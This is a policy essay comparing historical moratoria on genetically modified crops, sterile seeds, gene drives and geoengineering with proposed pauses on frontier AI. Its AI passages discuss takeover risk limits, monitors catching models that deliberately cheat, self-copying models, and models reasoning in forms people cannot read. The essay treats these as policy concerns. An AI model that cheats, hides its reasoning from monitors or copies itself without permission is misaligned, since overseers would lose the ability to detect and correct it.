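Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, assumed that India could have introduced the rice in 2002. Using pessimistic figures for its effect on health, they calculated that India had lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life because of ten years of delay. Valued at a deliberately low $500 per year, that loss comes to roughly $700 million.

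Wesseler and Zilberman's better-known figure, $199 million a year, is the smallest cost that India's government must have attributed to the rice for waiting to make sense. They treat this as a measure of the opposition's power, but the calculation assumes that the government had a finished product to refuse.

Glenn Stone, an anthropologist, and Dominic Glover, who studies rice, reject that assumption. In The Conversation's *The Philippines has rated Golden Rice safe*, they call the claim that the rice was nearly ready in 2002 "silly". The International Rice Research Institute (IRRI), which was breeding the rice, said in 2017 that it still had to develop varieties suitable for Asia. The Ecologist's *Golden rice* reported that after more than 14 years of work the best lines still yielded less than the same rice without the new trait. The starting date matters because if the first usable seed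 had appeared in 2012, the loss over Wesseler and Zilberman's decade would be zero.

Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, replied that regulation itself had slowed the breeding. Each insertion of the genes needs its own expensive approval, so breeders crossed a single insertion into local varieties instead of testing many side by side. This is a good point, and it means the two explanations partly overlap, because a breeder who can afford only one insertion has no alternative if that one lowers yields.

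The critics also point out that the Philippines halved vitamin A deficiency among its children with ordinary nutrition programmes. Wesseler and Zilberman answer that the deficiency remains common in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, where the alternatives may cost more.

A newer and larger estimate, Olvera's *Golden Rice Delay Dashboard* (2026), attributes about 106,000 child deaths in eleven countries between 2006 and 2024 to the campaign against the rice, with a range of 71,000 to 141,000. The estimate assumes the campaign caused the whole delay, so it isn't conservative about blame, although Reason's *Over 100,000 Kids Have Died Due to Greenpeace Blocking Genetically Enhanced Rice* (2026) called it conservative. The range reflects uncertainty about how many deaths vitamin A prevents, but not about how much of the delay the campaign caused.

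Opponents caused some of the delay. *Golden Rice's unfulfilled promise* quotes the Filipino plant breeder Emil Javier, who mentions their use of the courts, slow regulation and the time it took to perfect the technology. The Philippines cleared the rice for planting in 2021, and a court stopped the planting in 2024. The delay has very probably caused deaths, but nobody has convincingly worked out how many were due to the opposition.

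### Europe's losses

Europe's losses were financial. *The Maximum Incremental Social Tolerable Irreversible Costs (MISTICs)* (Wesseler, Scatasta and Nillesen, 2007) estimated that Spain gained about €135 million in roughly five years from planting insect-resistant maize early, and that France gave up about €310 million over the same period. For herbicide-tolerant sugar beet, *Biodiversity versus Transgenic Sugar Beet* (Demont, Wesseler and Tollens, 2003) estimated the EU's loss at €169 million a year.

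These figures are forecasts of what farmers would have done. The maize estimate takes its yields from a French field trial and assumes that farmers would have planted the seed on at most 30% of the maize area. Farm subsidies also inflate the estimate, and without them the annual French gain falls from €62 million to €36 million. The EU moratorium was not the only cause of the forgone gain, because an insect-resistant maize had been legal since 1998. Justus Wesseler co-wrote both studies and the Golden Rice estimate, so the three estimates aren't independent.

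### What the pauses prevented

A country that pauses cannot tell from its own experience whether the pause prevented a disaster or held back a harmless product. The best available comparison is with countries that went ahead.

The National Academies' review of 2016 found no established harm to consumers, so European shoppers avoided no known illness.

Growing modified crops did cause damage in the fields. American farmers began planting glyphosate-tolerant soybeans in 1996 and sprayed so much glyphosate that weeds evolved to survive it. By the mid-2000s Georgia had resistant Palmer amaranth, a weed that can ruin a cotton crop. In India the pink bollworm evolved to survive on cotton modified to kill it, but farmers in the south-western United States eradicated the insect by combining modified cotton with other measures, including the release of sterile moths. Good management could therefore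 prevent some of the harm a ban would have prevented, while keeping the benefits.

Resistant horseweed turned up in Delaware soybean fields in 2000, about four years after planting began, and resistant Palmer amaranth took closer to ten, so a two-year pause for more field trials would not have revealed either. European governments learned about both weeds by watching American farms, without suffering the damage themselves. A worldwide pause on frontier AI would rule out this way of learning, because no country would be going ahead for others to observe.

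Europe's pause also had benefits other than safety. By 2003 the EU had adopted rules on labelling and tracing, and rules followed on growing modified and ordinary crops near each other. Wesseler and colleagues thought that postponing approvals until such rules existed could be considered "a wise decision", though an expensive one. They reasoned that the gains went to a small number of maize farmers while everyone shared the worries, and that labels at least let people avoid the product.

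Europe probably didn't have to give up so much to get these rules. As the World Trade Organization's panel said, the EU could have approved crops on condition that companies labelled them. The rules also did little to make the public accept growing the crops, since more than half of the member states opted out as soon as they could in 2015.

### The formal case for waiting

A farmer who regrets buying a modified seed can buy a different one next year, but a gene that has spread into a wild plant may stay there permanently. When a harm is permanent and better evidence is coming, waiting has value because a government that waits can still say no. Economists call this a real option, by analogy with a financial contract that gives its owner the right, but not the obligation, to buy something.

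Wesseler and his co-authors used this idea to calculate the largest permanent cost that society should accept from a modified crop:

I* = R + W ÷ [β/(β − 1)]

- I* is the largest tolerable irreversible cost.
- R is the irreversible benefit, such as lasting gains to health from using less pesticide.
- W is the reversible net benefit, mainly farmers' extra profit.
- β is a number greater than 1, and β/(β − 1) is the hurdle rate, the factor by which reversible benefits must exceed net irreversible costs.

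Demont and colleagues calculate β from the risk-free interest rate r, the return δ that society gives up by waiting, and the volatility σ of the benefits:

β = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √{[(r − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2r/σ²}

Suppose r is 4.5%, δ is 8% and σ is 20%. Then β is about 3.4 and the hurdle rate is about 1.4. If a crop brings €60 million a year in reversible benefits and €1 million in irreversible ones, society should accept up to about €43 million a year in permanent damage. Under an ordinary cost-benefit test, the limit would be €61 million. A government that expected €50 million a year in damage would therefore approve the crop under the ordinary test but wait if it applied the hurdle rate. If σ doubles to 40%, the hurdle rate rises to 2.3 and the limit falls to about €27 million.

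Demont and colleagues found a limit of roughly €1 a year per household for sugar beet. If the average household would pay more than that to avoid a possible loss of biodiversity, the moratorium was right. The maize limit was also below €1 per person, but it came to as much as €54 million a year for France as a whole, so a minister could make it look small or large by choosing which figure to cite.

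A serious weakness of the method is that it takes volatility from past farm profits, so a crop with erratic earnings faces a high hurdle even if biologists understand it perfectly. The rule also gives only a threshold for how bad the damage would have to be, not an estimate of the damage.

### The same reasoning with a much larger loss

The formula isn't much help when applied directly to AI. I* can never exceed R + W, so if the expected permanent loss is greater than all the benefits, the result is to wait, whatever the hurdle rate. The formula doesn't show whether anyone would learn anything by waiting.

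In Wesseler and Zilberman's Golden Rice model, the learning term h is the rate at which decisive evidence arrives. In a simplified version with invented numbers, a safe product is worth 100, the chance that the product is dangerous is 5%, and the discount rate is 3%. If evidence takes two years on average, h is 0.5, and the delay multiplies the value of a later approval by 0.5/(0.5 + 0.03), or about 0.94. The worst-case loss is 100 for a crop and 10,000 for an AI system.

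| Choice | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Plant the crop now | 95 − 5% of 100 | 90 |
| Wait for evidence about the crop | 95 × 0.94 | About 90 |
| Build the AI system now | 95 − 5% of 10,000 | −405 |
| Wait, if evidence arrives without building anything more capable | 95 × 0.94 | About 90 |
| Wait, if no evidence ever arrives | No benefit and no loss | 0 |
| Learn from a contained, more capable model with a 0.5% chance of the same catastrophe | About 89 − 50 | About 39 |
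| The same, with a 1% chance | About 89 − 100 | About −11 |

Waiting makes little difference for the crop. For the AI system, waiting is far better than building, but nearly all the value of waiting comes from what the government learns. If only more capable models can provide the evidence, a total ban on building them prevents the catastrophe but also keeps anyone from finding out whether the system was safe. In this example, building one to learn is worthwhile only if the chance of catastrophe is below about 0.9%.

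The value of a pause depends largely on what researchers can learn from existing models. Amodei thought a pause in 2023 would have taught them little. They can learn more today, for instance by testing whether monitors catch deliberate cheating. But some dangers may appear only in more capable models.

### Overhang and the ways to slow down

A pause can also lead to a sudden jump in capability when it ends. Suppose that during a two-year ban on large training runs, researchers keep improving their training methods, doubling each year what a given amount of computing can achieve. The first run after the ban would get a fourfold improvement all at once on the same chips. This stored progress is called an overhang. Modified crops never posed this problem to the same degree, because even a backlog of new varieties would take seasons to multiply and would need farmers willing to buy them.

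Larsen and colleagues note that almost every way of slowing AI creates some overhang. They consider the overhang harmful on balance only if the harm from faster progress afterwards outweighs the benefit of the extra time. Lifting a limit gradually helps reduce that harm.

Shortly after the employees' statement in the summer, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* compared four methods the American government could use.

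| Method | What may build up | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full pause, with all computing spent on serving customers | Training data and more efficient methods | Meant only as a stopgap |
| Fixed shares of computing, such as 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | Chips that companies can switch back to research | Gains most of its time while models are still relatively weak |
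| A ban on using models less than nine months old for AI research | Newer models that companies have but can't use for research | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
| A limit on risk, set by outside assessors | Probably less, if assessors count stored progress as a risk | Depends on judgement, so companies and governments can put pressure on it |

The group would start with the simplest method and move towards the limit on risk, which it considers the best method if governments can run it competently. It wants most of the extra time to come late, when AI is more dangerous but also more useful for safety research. The nine-month rule achieves this better than fixed shares of computing because it slows progress more at high levels of capability.

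The AI Futures Project gives an example of a risk limit that lets each company run a 1% chance per month of causing a permanent AI takeover. With three companies over 18 months, that adds up to about 42%. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that this is enormously high, and contrasts it with American aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. It accepts the figure because the alternative it considers is a race at full speed, for which its example assumes a 75% chance of takeover. Someone who thinks a long international pause is possible would reject the 1% limit, because they would compare it with that pause instead.

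Competition also limits how long one country can pause. The group estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. An international agreement could last much longer, but more unused chips would accumulate. If the agreement collapsed, AI could advance extremely fast.

### Did precaution overshoot?

People who oppose an AI pause can make a strong argument from this history. Governments stopped or delayed modified crops because of harms that mostly never appeared. Farmers lost income, some children probably died, and several bans continued long after the evidence had improved. Governments that overreacted so badly to maize will probably do the same with AI.

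The usual reply is that a mild outcome in one technology is weak evidence about another with a much larger worst case. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, makes the underlying argument in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). He says that anyone who thinks unrestrained development could realistically destroy humanity, and still opposes restraint, is in effect saying that in those cases "our plan is to die". He mainly wants governments to have the option of slowing down if the evidence gets worse.

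The reply's arithmetic is right. In the invented example, building the AI system at once is a terrible bet even though 95 of every 100 alarms are false. The good record of modified crops is a reason to assume that fewer than 5% of alarms are true, but the share would have to fall below 1% before building at once did better than never building.

But the same reply would justify stopping almost anything that someone can imagine causing a catastrophe. Anyone who makes it needs evidence that the catastrophe is a realistic possibility, and the Hugging Face attack is better evidence than opponents of modified food ever had. Anyone making this argument must also count what could go wrong during the wait. Wesseler and Zilberman call the strong form of precaution logically inconsistent and want regulators to compare costs with benefits. A rule based only on the dangers of acting would leave out harms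 like the children going blind. Carlsmith lists several ways restraint on AI could backfire, including overhang, a dangerous concentration of power, and an advantage for authoritarian governments.

The objection is stronger as a warning about how governments run a pause than as a case against starting one. India's brinjal moratorium and Kenya's import ban had no date by which anyone had to weigh the pause's harms against what they had learned from it. A severe worst case doesn't justify leaving out that date. If anything, an AI pause needs such a date more, because each month of waiting may add to the overhang.

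## Conditional moratoria adopted by treaty conferences

Most pauses on modified organisms came after farmers somewhere had begun to grow them. Members of the Convention on Biological Diversity have tried to act earlier, with decisions on sterile seeds in 2000, climate geoengineering in 2010 and gene drives in 2018. These decisions resemble a pause on an AI capability more than an import ban does, because they were meant to apply everywhere and to take effect before anyone depended on the technology.

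None of the three decisions is legally binding. *The De-Legalization of Novel Biotechnology Governance under the Convention on Biological Diversity* (Tsioumani and Rabitz, 2025) uses a standard test of how law-like an international rule is. The criteria are whether the rule binds anyone, whether its content is clear, and whether a third party has authority to interpret and apply it. The three decisions do badly on all three criteria, but at least one may have had an effect.

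### Seeds that farmers can't replant

In March 1998 the cotton-seed company Delta and Pine Land and the US Department of Agriculture obtained a patent on a way to make crops whose seeds don't germinate. Campaigners called the method "Terminator".

The design used three inserted genes. The first makes a toxin that kills the plant embryo late in the seed's development, but a stretch of DNA blocks the gene. The second makes an enzyme that can cut out the block, and the third makes a protein that keeps the enzyme switched off. Before selling the seed, the company soaks it in an antibiotic that disables the protein, so the enzyme removes the block. The farmer gets a normal crop, but the grain won't grow if anyone plants it. Cotton, wheat and soybean farmers, who can otherwise save seed, would have to buy it every year.

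At the convention's conference in Nairobi in May 2000, governments recommended in decision V/5 that members approve no field tests of such seeds "until appropriate scientific data can justify such testing". For commercial use, they also asked for transparent assessments of the effects on ecology, farmers' livelihoods, food security and health, and proof that the conditions for "safe and beneficial use" had been met.

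Nobody could say for certain when these conditions were met. The decision does not define "appropriate" data, and "beneficial" leaves room for argument about who benefits, so each government would judge for itself. The separate, lower standard for field tests was sensible, though, because it let a government approve a trial based on greenhouse results before deciding whether farmers should ever use the seed.

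Several governments soon tried to loosen the decision. In February 2005 campaigners published leaked instructions for Canada's delegates to seek wording that would allow field tests and commercial use. At a meeting in Granada in January 2006, Australia, Canada and New Zealand supported a reference to "case by case" risk assessment, which would have let a regulator treat a sterile seed like any other modified crop. Developing countries objected, and in Curitiba that March the full conference dropped the phrase and reaffirmed the original decision.

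### Did the decision stop sterile seeds?

No company is known to have sold a sterile-seed crop, but the decision may not be the reason. The most important company, Monsanto, had promised in October 1999 not to commercialise the technology, seven months before the Nairobi conference. It was trying to buy Delta and Pine Land at the time, and the head of the Rockefeller Foundation had urged it to make the promise. AstraZeneca, another large seed company, had made a similar promise.

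Monsanto gave up little, because its patents and contracts already forbade farmers to save its seed, and maize hybrids don't breed true anyway. The technology wasn't ready either, since Delta and Pine Land had tested it only in greenhouses. Delta and Pine Land was an American company outside the convention's reach, so it could have run field trials at home whatever the members decided. It apparently never did, which suggests that technical trouble and public hostility held it back more than the decision did.

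The decision probably made the retreat harder to reverse. By 2006, campaigners had noticed that Monsanto's published promise covered only food crops, and the following year the company completed its purchase of Delta and Pine Land, whose main business was cotton. Monsanto could narrow its promise at any time, but governments could loosen the conference decision only by consensus. The consensus rule, which had allowed six exporters to block an agreement at Cartagena, protected an existing one in Curitiba.

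Some large markets also had their own laws. India's 2001 law on plant varieties excludes sterile-seed varieties from registration, and Brazil's 2005 biosafety law bans their use and sale. It is hard to tell how much decision V/5 influenced either law, because the public campaign began earlier.

The seed companies' retreat explains most of why sterile seeds never reached the market, and the treaty conference's decision helps explain why nobody found it easy to try again. Keeping the seeds off the market also had a drawback. Supporters argued that sterile seeds would help keep modified genes from spreading, which might have helped American rice farmers in 2006, when traces of unapproved modified rice were found in the US commercial supply.

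### How a gene drive spreads

An engineered gene drive reaches nearly all of an animal's offspring because it copies itself from one chromosome of a pair to the other. It contains the instructions for the CRISPR cutting enzyme and for a guide that directs the enzyme to one site in the DNA. In an animal with one copy of the drive, the enzyme cuts the partner chromosome at that site. The cell repairs the cut using the chromosome that carries the drive as a template, which copies the drive into the partner.

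If copying always works, mating is random and the drive doesn't harm its carriers, a parent passes on a drive-free gene copy only if it inherited no drive from either side. A drive that starts as a share p of the gene copies at that site therefore leaves a drive-free share of (1 − p)² after one generation, and of (1 − p) raised to the power 2ⁿ after n generations. A drive that starts at 1% reaches about 8% after three generations, 28% after five, 72% after seven and 99% after nine. An ordinary harmless gene would stay at around 1%.

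Real gene drives are less reliable, because some harm their carriers, copying sometimes fails, and insects can evolve resistance. But in September 2018 Kyros Kyrou and colleagues at Imperial College London reported that a drive that makes female mosquitoes infertile had spread through caged populations within 7 to 11 generations, and the populations then collapsed.

Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, so a drive like this could save many lives. But mosquitoes carrying it could also fly into the next country, and the Protocol's consent procedure, which covers deliberate shipments, can't do much about that. In this respect, gene drives resemble frontier AI more than modified maize does.

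### The conditions of 2018

At the convention's 2016 conference in Cancún, more than 160 campaign groups called for a moratorium on gene drives. GMWatch's *Four steps forward one leap back on global governance of synthetic biology* quotes Dana Perls of Friends of the Earth, who wanted no releases "without an international governance mechanism in place". Governments refused the moratorium but urged each other to be cautious.

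Campaigners sought a moratorium again in Sharm el-Sheikh in November 2018, but governments agreed on conditions instead. Under decision 14/19, governments should consider releasing a gene-drive organism, even as an experiment, only after a sound case-by-case risk assessment and with risk management measures in place. Where appropriate, they should also have "sought or obtained" the consent of indigenous peoples and local communities who might be affected.

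The conditions for releasing gene drives are clearer than those for sterile seeds. An outsider can check whether a risk assessment exists, and the members have since welcomed voluntary guidance on how to do one. But the consent condition is very weak. Consent must be "sought or obtained", so a government that asks a community and is refused has still sought it. The condition also applies only in line with national law and circumstances. The decision does not require consent at global level for gene drives, although CBD Alliance's *Target 17* (2022), from a network of campaign groups, interprets it that way. The government that wants the release decides whether it has met the conditions, and neighbouring countries have no vote.

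In Curitiba, governments rejected case-by-case assessment for sterile seeds, but twelve years later they adopted it for gene drives, partly because gene drives had public-health supporters. Sterile seeds would mainly have increased seed companies' revenue, whereas a ban on gene drives might have deprived African countries of a tool against malaria. Tsioumani and Rabitz report that some African governments, as well as Australia and New Zealand, were considering gene drives against disease or invasive species. A technology can therefore gain firm support before it reaches the market.

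National governments still hold the real power to stop a release. In August 2025, Burkina Faso's military government shut down work in the country by Target Malaria, a research project whose eventual aim was to use gene drives. The government did not need a decision from the convention to do this. The modified mosquitoes that the project had released did not carry a gene drive.

### Geoengineering and the small-study exemption

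In Nagoya in October 2010, the convention's members addressed geoengineering, meaning deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate. Decision X/33 invites governments to ensure that no such activity that may affect biodiversity takes place "until there is an adequate scientific basis on which to justify such activities" and until they have considered its environmental, social and economic risks. "Adequate" is as vague as "appropriate" was in the decision on seeds, and the members again appointed nobody to judge whether the condition had been met.

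The decision exempted small scientific studies in a controlled setting, if researchers need specific data and assess the possible effects beforehand. This is a good idea because research can produce the evidence that the decision requires. However, the drafters gave no figure for "small". In July 2012, a private project spread about 100 tonnes of iron sulphate in the Pacific off western Canada to feed plankton. This was not a controlled setting, but the decision included no way to punish the project. An AI pause with a similar exemption couldn't rely on size, since a small experiment with a very capable model may be more dangerous than a large one with a weak model.

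### The votes of 2025 and 2026

Campaigners have since tried to get a broader pause. In October 2025 in Abu Dhabi, members of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which include governments and conservation groups, narrowly rejected a moratorium on releasing genetically engineered wild species. They instead adopted a policy on synthetic biology that favours precaution and case-by-case judgement. A successful motion wouldn't have bound governments, but it would have given campaigners a strong argument at the convention's next conference, in Yerevan a year later.

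One difficulty was the scope of synthetic biology, which has no agreed definition. According to Tsioumani and Rabitz, the convention's working definition covers anything from gene-edited plants already on sale to speculative methods of engineering whole populations. A moratorium on all of it would affect many more interests than the moratorium on sterile seeds did.

The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Synthetic biology* (2026), the draft that governments took to Yerevan, contained no moratorium in its operative paragraphs. Even the call for a precautionary approach was still in square brackets. Much of the text concerned a voluntary plan to help countries build expertise and share technology.

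The sharpest dispute was over whether to set up another expert group, which could cover AI and computational biology, among other subjects. Sirinathsinghji and Lim (2026), in *CBD*, writing for the campaign group Third World Network, record that Egypt, South Africa and Tanzania spoke for the group at the preparatory talks in Nairobi that summer. They also record that the EU, Japan and Mexico were among those that supported it in writing. Argentina, Panama and Zimbabwe spoke against it. Panama called the process a poor use of resources, and Australia and New Zealand also wanted to end the process.

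The Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity announced on 31 October that the conference had adopted a decision on synthetic biology. The announcement mentions no moratorium, and Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) does not list synthetic biology among the key outcomes. It is therefore very unlikely that governments agreed to a new pause. The next conference is in Ecuador in 2028.

This fits a longer pattern of retreat. In 2022 the members set up a regular process to look ahead for new developments, and its experts chose five priorities, including gene drives, self-spreading vaccines for wildlife, and the combination of AI with synthetic biology. In 2024 the conference only "noted" the experts' work and dropped the priorities. Third World Network blames a group of mostly countries that grow and export modified organisms for this.

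Tsioumani and Rabitz give a similar explanation in less partisan terms. In the 1990s most developing countries had little biotechnology of their own and saw mainly risks, but Brazil, China and India are now major producers. The EU has moved towards looser rules for gene-edited crops, and environmental campaigners have turned to climate change. Tsioumani and Rabitz consider the more hopeful possibility that these soft decisions are early steps towards binding law, just as the 2002 voluntary guidelines on sharing the benefits of genetic resources led to a treaty in 2010. They think the evidence is against this, and the Yerevan draft gives little reason to disagree.

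### Red lines for AI

In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and AI researchers, launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines during the UN General Assembly. They asked governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026. The call leaves governments to choose the limits, though its organisers suggest some, such as limits on AI control of nuclear weapons and on AI systems that copy themselves without permission. The deadline is now less than four weeks away, and governments are not close to an agreement.

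A month later the Future of Life Institute published a statement structured as a conditional moratorium. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks, until most scientists agree that developers will do it safely and keep the result under control, and until the public strongly supports it. More than 100,000 people signed within weeks.

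These conditions have the same weaknesses as decision V/5 and Ramesh's moratorium on brinjal. Even after hundreds of studies, scientists couldn't agree on whether there was a consensus about genetically modified food, and nobody is responsible under the statement for declaring one for AI. An opinion poll could measure public support, but someone would have to write the question and decide how much support is enough. The statement doesn't need this detail as a campaign text, but a government would have to add it if it copied the wording into law.

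Governments' own declarations have the opposite problem: they set no condition under which a developer would have to stop, so nobody could prove a breach. About 60 countries, including China, signed such a statement on AI at the Paris summit in February 2025, although the United States and Britain refused. In September 2026, 22 countries made another, declaring that AI must stay under human control.

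### Is it still early enough for any AI capability?

It is almost certainly too late for a treaty conference to adopt a moratorium on automated AI research before developers have a stake in it. Anthropic's models already write most of its code, and every leading developer would lose money and time by giving up such automation. A conference could still call for restraint, but it would face established interests, as did the negotiators who discussed genetically modified maize in 1999.

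A moratorium on AI control of nuclear launches would be much easier to agree on, because nobody sells such systems. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi also affirmed that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. A wider declaration would be worth having, but it wouldn't slow frontier AI.

Self-copying is not an especially promising case for a moratorium. Developers would lose little from a ban at first, since no customer wants an AI agent that spreads to computers without permission. But a model may become able to copy itself simply because it is good at programming and hacking, whereas Delta and Pine Land had to build sterility into its seeds on purpose. A ban on the ability would then be a ban on very capable models, which would meet commercial resistance. Governments could more easily agree that nobody should train a model to copy itself or test such a model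 outside strict containment.

The best candidate may be the design choice to build models that do most of their reasoning in a form people can't read. In July 2025 Tomek Korbak and colleagues from several companies and research groups warned that developers could lose the ability to monitor models' written reasoning, and asked them to consider this when designing new ones. As with sterile seeds, a substitute exists, because models can reason in words, and only a few companies would have to hold back. Governments could recommend that developers release no such model until outside evaluators had shown that monitors caught deliberate cheating at least as often as they did in a named model that reasons in words. That condition is far more precise than "appropriate scientific data".

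This opportunity may not last long. GPT-6 Astra can already solve fairly hard mathematics problems without writing anything down, and a company that finds a cheaper way for its models to reason will want to use it. Decision V/5 came 26 months after the sterile-seed patent, which was quick for a treaty conference but would be far too slow here. The seed case suggests a faster route, in which the few companies concerned make a promise first and governments then turn it into a decision that no company can narrow by itself. Both the United States and China would have to support that decision, and evaluators would need enough access to see how the models reason.

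## How moratoria end, and why some do not

Swiss voters approved a five-year pause on genetically modified crops in 2005, and it now runs until the end of 2030. The EU's pause of 1999 had no end date, yet approvals resumed after about five years. An end date evidently doesn't guarantee that a pause will end. More depends on who has to act to end it and what happens if nobody does.

### The right to a second look

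The Cartagena Protocol has no procedure for ending a general ban. Article 12 covers only individual decisions, which an importing government may change at any time in light of new scientific information about possible harm. The government then has 30 days to tell the Biosafety Clearing-House and every company that had notified it of shipments of the organism concerned, and it must give reasons.

An exporter or the exporting country can also ask the importing country to review a decision on seed. Article 12 of the Cartagena Protocol to the Convention on Biological Diversity lists two grounds: a change in circumstances that may affect the outcome of the risk assessment, or new scientific or technical information. The importing country must reply in writing, with reasons, within 90 days. For example, if a government refused a modified maize because a wild relative might grow near the fields,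 and a later survey found none, the exporter could submit the survey and request a review.

The importer reviews its own decision and can still say no. No outside body hears an appeal, and the article sets no consequence for missing the deadline. An exporter also can't use this right against a ban on grain, or against a government that has never made a decision.

Even so, Article 12 lets an outsider force a government to explain itself by a fixed date. Most of the national moratoria had no such rule. India's pause on genetically modified brinjal, still in force after nearly 17 years, set no date by which the government had to reconsider.

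### Four pauses compared

| Pause | Stated condition for ending | Deadline | Who decided | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 1999 | EU rules on labelling and tracing | None | European Commission, after ministers failed to agree | Approvals resumed in 2004; cultivation stayed rare |
| Switzerland, 2005 | None in the text, though research and new rules were to follow | November 2010 | Voters, then parliament | Five extensions, now to the end of 2030 |
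| Peru, 2011 | None in the text, though the state was to build up its biosafety capacity | December 2021 | Congress | Extended to the end of 2035 |
| Kenya, 2012 | Enough information to show that modified food is safe | None | Cabinet | Lifted in October 2022, then years of litigation |

The EU's new rules on labelling and tracing took effect in April 2004. Ministers still couldn't agree that month on Bt11, an insect-resistant sweetcorn, so the Commission approved it for import in May. Giving the five governments the labelling and tracing rules they had asked for was enough to restart approvals, even though the seven that had demanded proof of "no adverse effect" never got it.

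Little changed for European farmers after the moratorium ended. The EU has since approved only one more genetically modified crop for planting, the Amflora starch potato, in 2010. Its maker, BASF, stopped selling it in Europe two years later, and a court annulled the approval in 2013. MON 810 maize, which the EU had authorised before the moratorium, is still the only modified crop that European farmers grow, mostly in Spain.

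A larger change came in June 2026, when the European Parliament approved new rules for gene-edited plants. Plants that the rules treat as conventional will need an entry in a public database and a label on the seed bag, but no label on food (Schuller, *Gentech*, 2026). The EU thus loosened a restriction by redefining what it covers, and no one had to declare modified crops safe. The new rules did not ease restrictions on older kinds of modified crop. An Austrian member of the Parliament who welcomed the vote stressed that these remain banned in Austria (APA-OTS, *Bernhuber pocht auf praxistaugliche Umsetzung bei neuen Züchtungsmethoden*, 2026).

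Kenya's cabinet lifted its import ban on 3 October 2022, during the worst drought in about 40 years, and also allowed farmers to grow approved genetically modified crops. It cited expert reports, but nobody had defined how much information would be enough to lift the ban, so opponents could easily dispute that the condition had been met. The cabinet had also imposed and lifted the ban without much procedure, which gave opponents much of their case. They went to court, arguing among other things that the government hadn't consulted the public, and the High Court suspended imports within two months. Judges dismissed one challenge in October 2023 and another in November 2024, but in March 2025 the Court of Appeal froze imports and planting again while it considered an appeal.

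Peru's law of December 2011 banned the release of modified organisms into the environment for ten years. It exempted grain for food and feed, and research in closed facilities. The state was to use the time to train staff, equip laboratories and compile inventories of native crops and their wild relatives. Peru has thousands of potato varieties, and an assessor needs to know what grows where before estimating how far a modified gene might spread. In January 2021, almost a year before the ban was due to expire, Peru extended it to the end of 2035, arguing that this work was unfinished. The preparations were sensible, but the state responsible for finishing them also wanted the pause and lost nothing by delaying.

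### Switzerland's five extensions

Switzerland's moratorium on genetically modified crops is the best-documented case of a temporary pause becoming a lasting one, because the government had to give a reason for each extension. Parliament advised voters to reject the original proposal (Bundesversammlung, *Volksinitiative «für Lebensmittel aus gentechnikfreier Landwirtschaft»*, 2005), but 55.67% of voters and every canton approved it, according to the campaign alliance SAG (2025). The moratorium stopped commercial planting but allowed field trials so that scientists could study the crops in the meantime.

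| Decision | New end date | Main stated reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Popular vote, 27 November 2005 | 27 November 2010 | Let farmers market their produce as free of GMOs; gather evidence and write rules to protect conventional farming |
| Parliament, 19 March 2010 | 27 November 2013 | Let a national research programme finish and turn its results into rules |
| Parliament, 22 March 2013 | 27 November 2017 | Public opposition; GMO-free farming as a mark of quality |
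| Parliament, 16 June 2017 | 31 December 2021 | The same |
| Parliament, 2022 | 31 December 2025 | Too little evidence on gene-edited plants; no agreement on how to regulate them |
| Parliament, June 2025 | End of 2030 | More time for a separate law on plants from new breeding techniques |

The 2010 extension was meant to allow time for the research programme, which had begun in December 2005 and was due to report in mid-2012. The Federal Council's *GMO-free agriculture* (2009) shows that the government also gave two ministries until October 2013 to draft rules for keeping genetically modified and ordinary crops apart.

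The programme reported in August 2012. Its researchers found no harm to health or the environment from the modified plants they had studied, and thought that farmers could grow modified and ordinary crops in the same country at reasonable cost. They expected only modest economic benefits for Swiss farmers. The field trials had been worth allowing, since they showed that modified, mildew-resistant wheat that did well in the greenhouse could do badly outdoors. Simon Zeller and colleagues found in 2010 that some lines yielded up to 56% less outdoors than unmodified wheat.

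The evidence was ready on time and was mostly reassuring. Parliament still extended the pause seven months later, citing public opinion and marketing rather than missing evidence. In 2017 it clearly rejected a government plan for special zones where farmers could grow modified crops. It also deleted the government's duty to write rules for keeping modified and conventional crops apart, according to the Bundesrat's *Botschaft zur Änderung des Gentechnikgesetzes* (2021). After that, the law no longer required anyone to do the work that would have allowed the pause to end.

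According to the same government document, 80% of the 116 respondents to the consultation before the next extension supported it, including all 25 cantons that replied. The federal expert committee on biosafety opposed it. Several research organisations took no position and pointed out that the decision did not rest on scientific criteria.

Gene editing then became a new reason to wait. When parliament extended the pause in 2022, it ordered the government to draft a risk-based approval system for plants from new breeding techniques, according to BAFU's *Bundesgesetz über Pflanzen aus neuen Züchtungstechnologien* (2025). In late 2024 the government planned to extend the pause by only two years and send parliament a bill in early 2026, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss GMO moratorium to be extended by two years* (2024). It soon asked for five years instead, which the business federation economiesuisse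 called unnecessary in *Gentech-Moratorium* (2025). Parliament agreed to extend the pause to the end of 2030, according to SECB's *Marketing of genetically modified organisms*.

The dispute is more active in 2026 than it has been for years. Campaigners filed a popular initiative for GMO-free food in February, according to StopOGM's *Initiative «Pour des aliments sans OGM» déposée le 27 février 2026* (2026), so the Swiss may well vote on the subject again. After the European Parliament's decision in June, the industry association scienceindustries demanded looser Swiss rules in *New breeding methods* (2026). Schuller reports that opponents want the government to develop ways to detect gene-edited imports and to check for them everywhere.

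None of this was undemocratic, since most Swiss people didn't want the crops, and they probably gave up little by refusing them. But after 2012 the moratorium no longer served to allow time for the research that had justified its first extension. A government that wants a lasting ban for reasons of taste or marketing can pass one, and people who invest in research can then plan for it.

### Three ways to write an exit

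An expiry date is the easiest exit condition to check, but renewal then depends only on whether enough people still want the pause. In Switzerland that meant a majority in parliament, which was always available. Treaty decisions usually need consensus, so one government can end a pause that expires unless renewed, or indefinitely preserve one that continues until lifted. The latter rule has helped the decision against sterile seeds survive since 2000. Whether a pause ends or continues by default may therefore matter more than its length.

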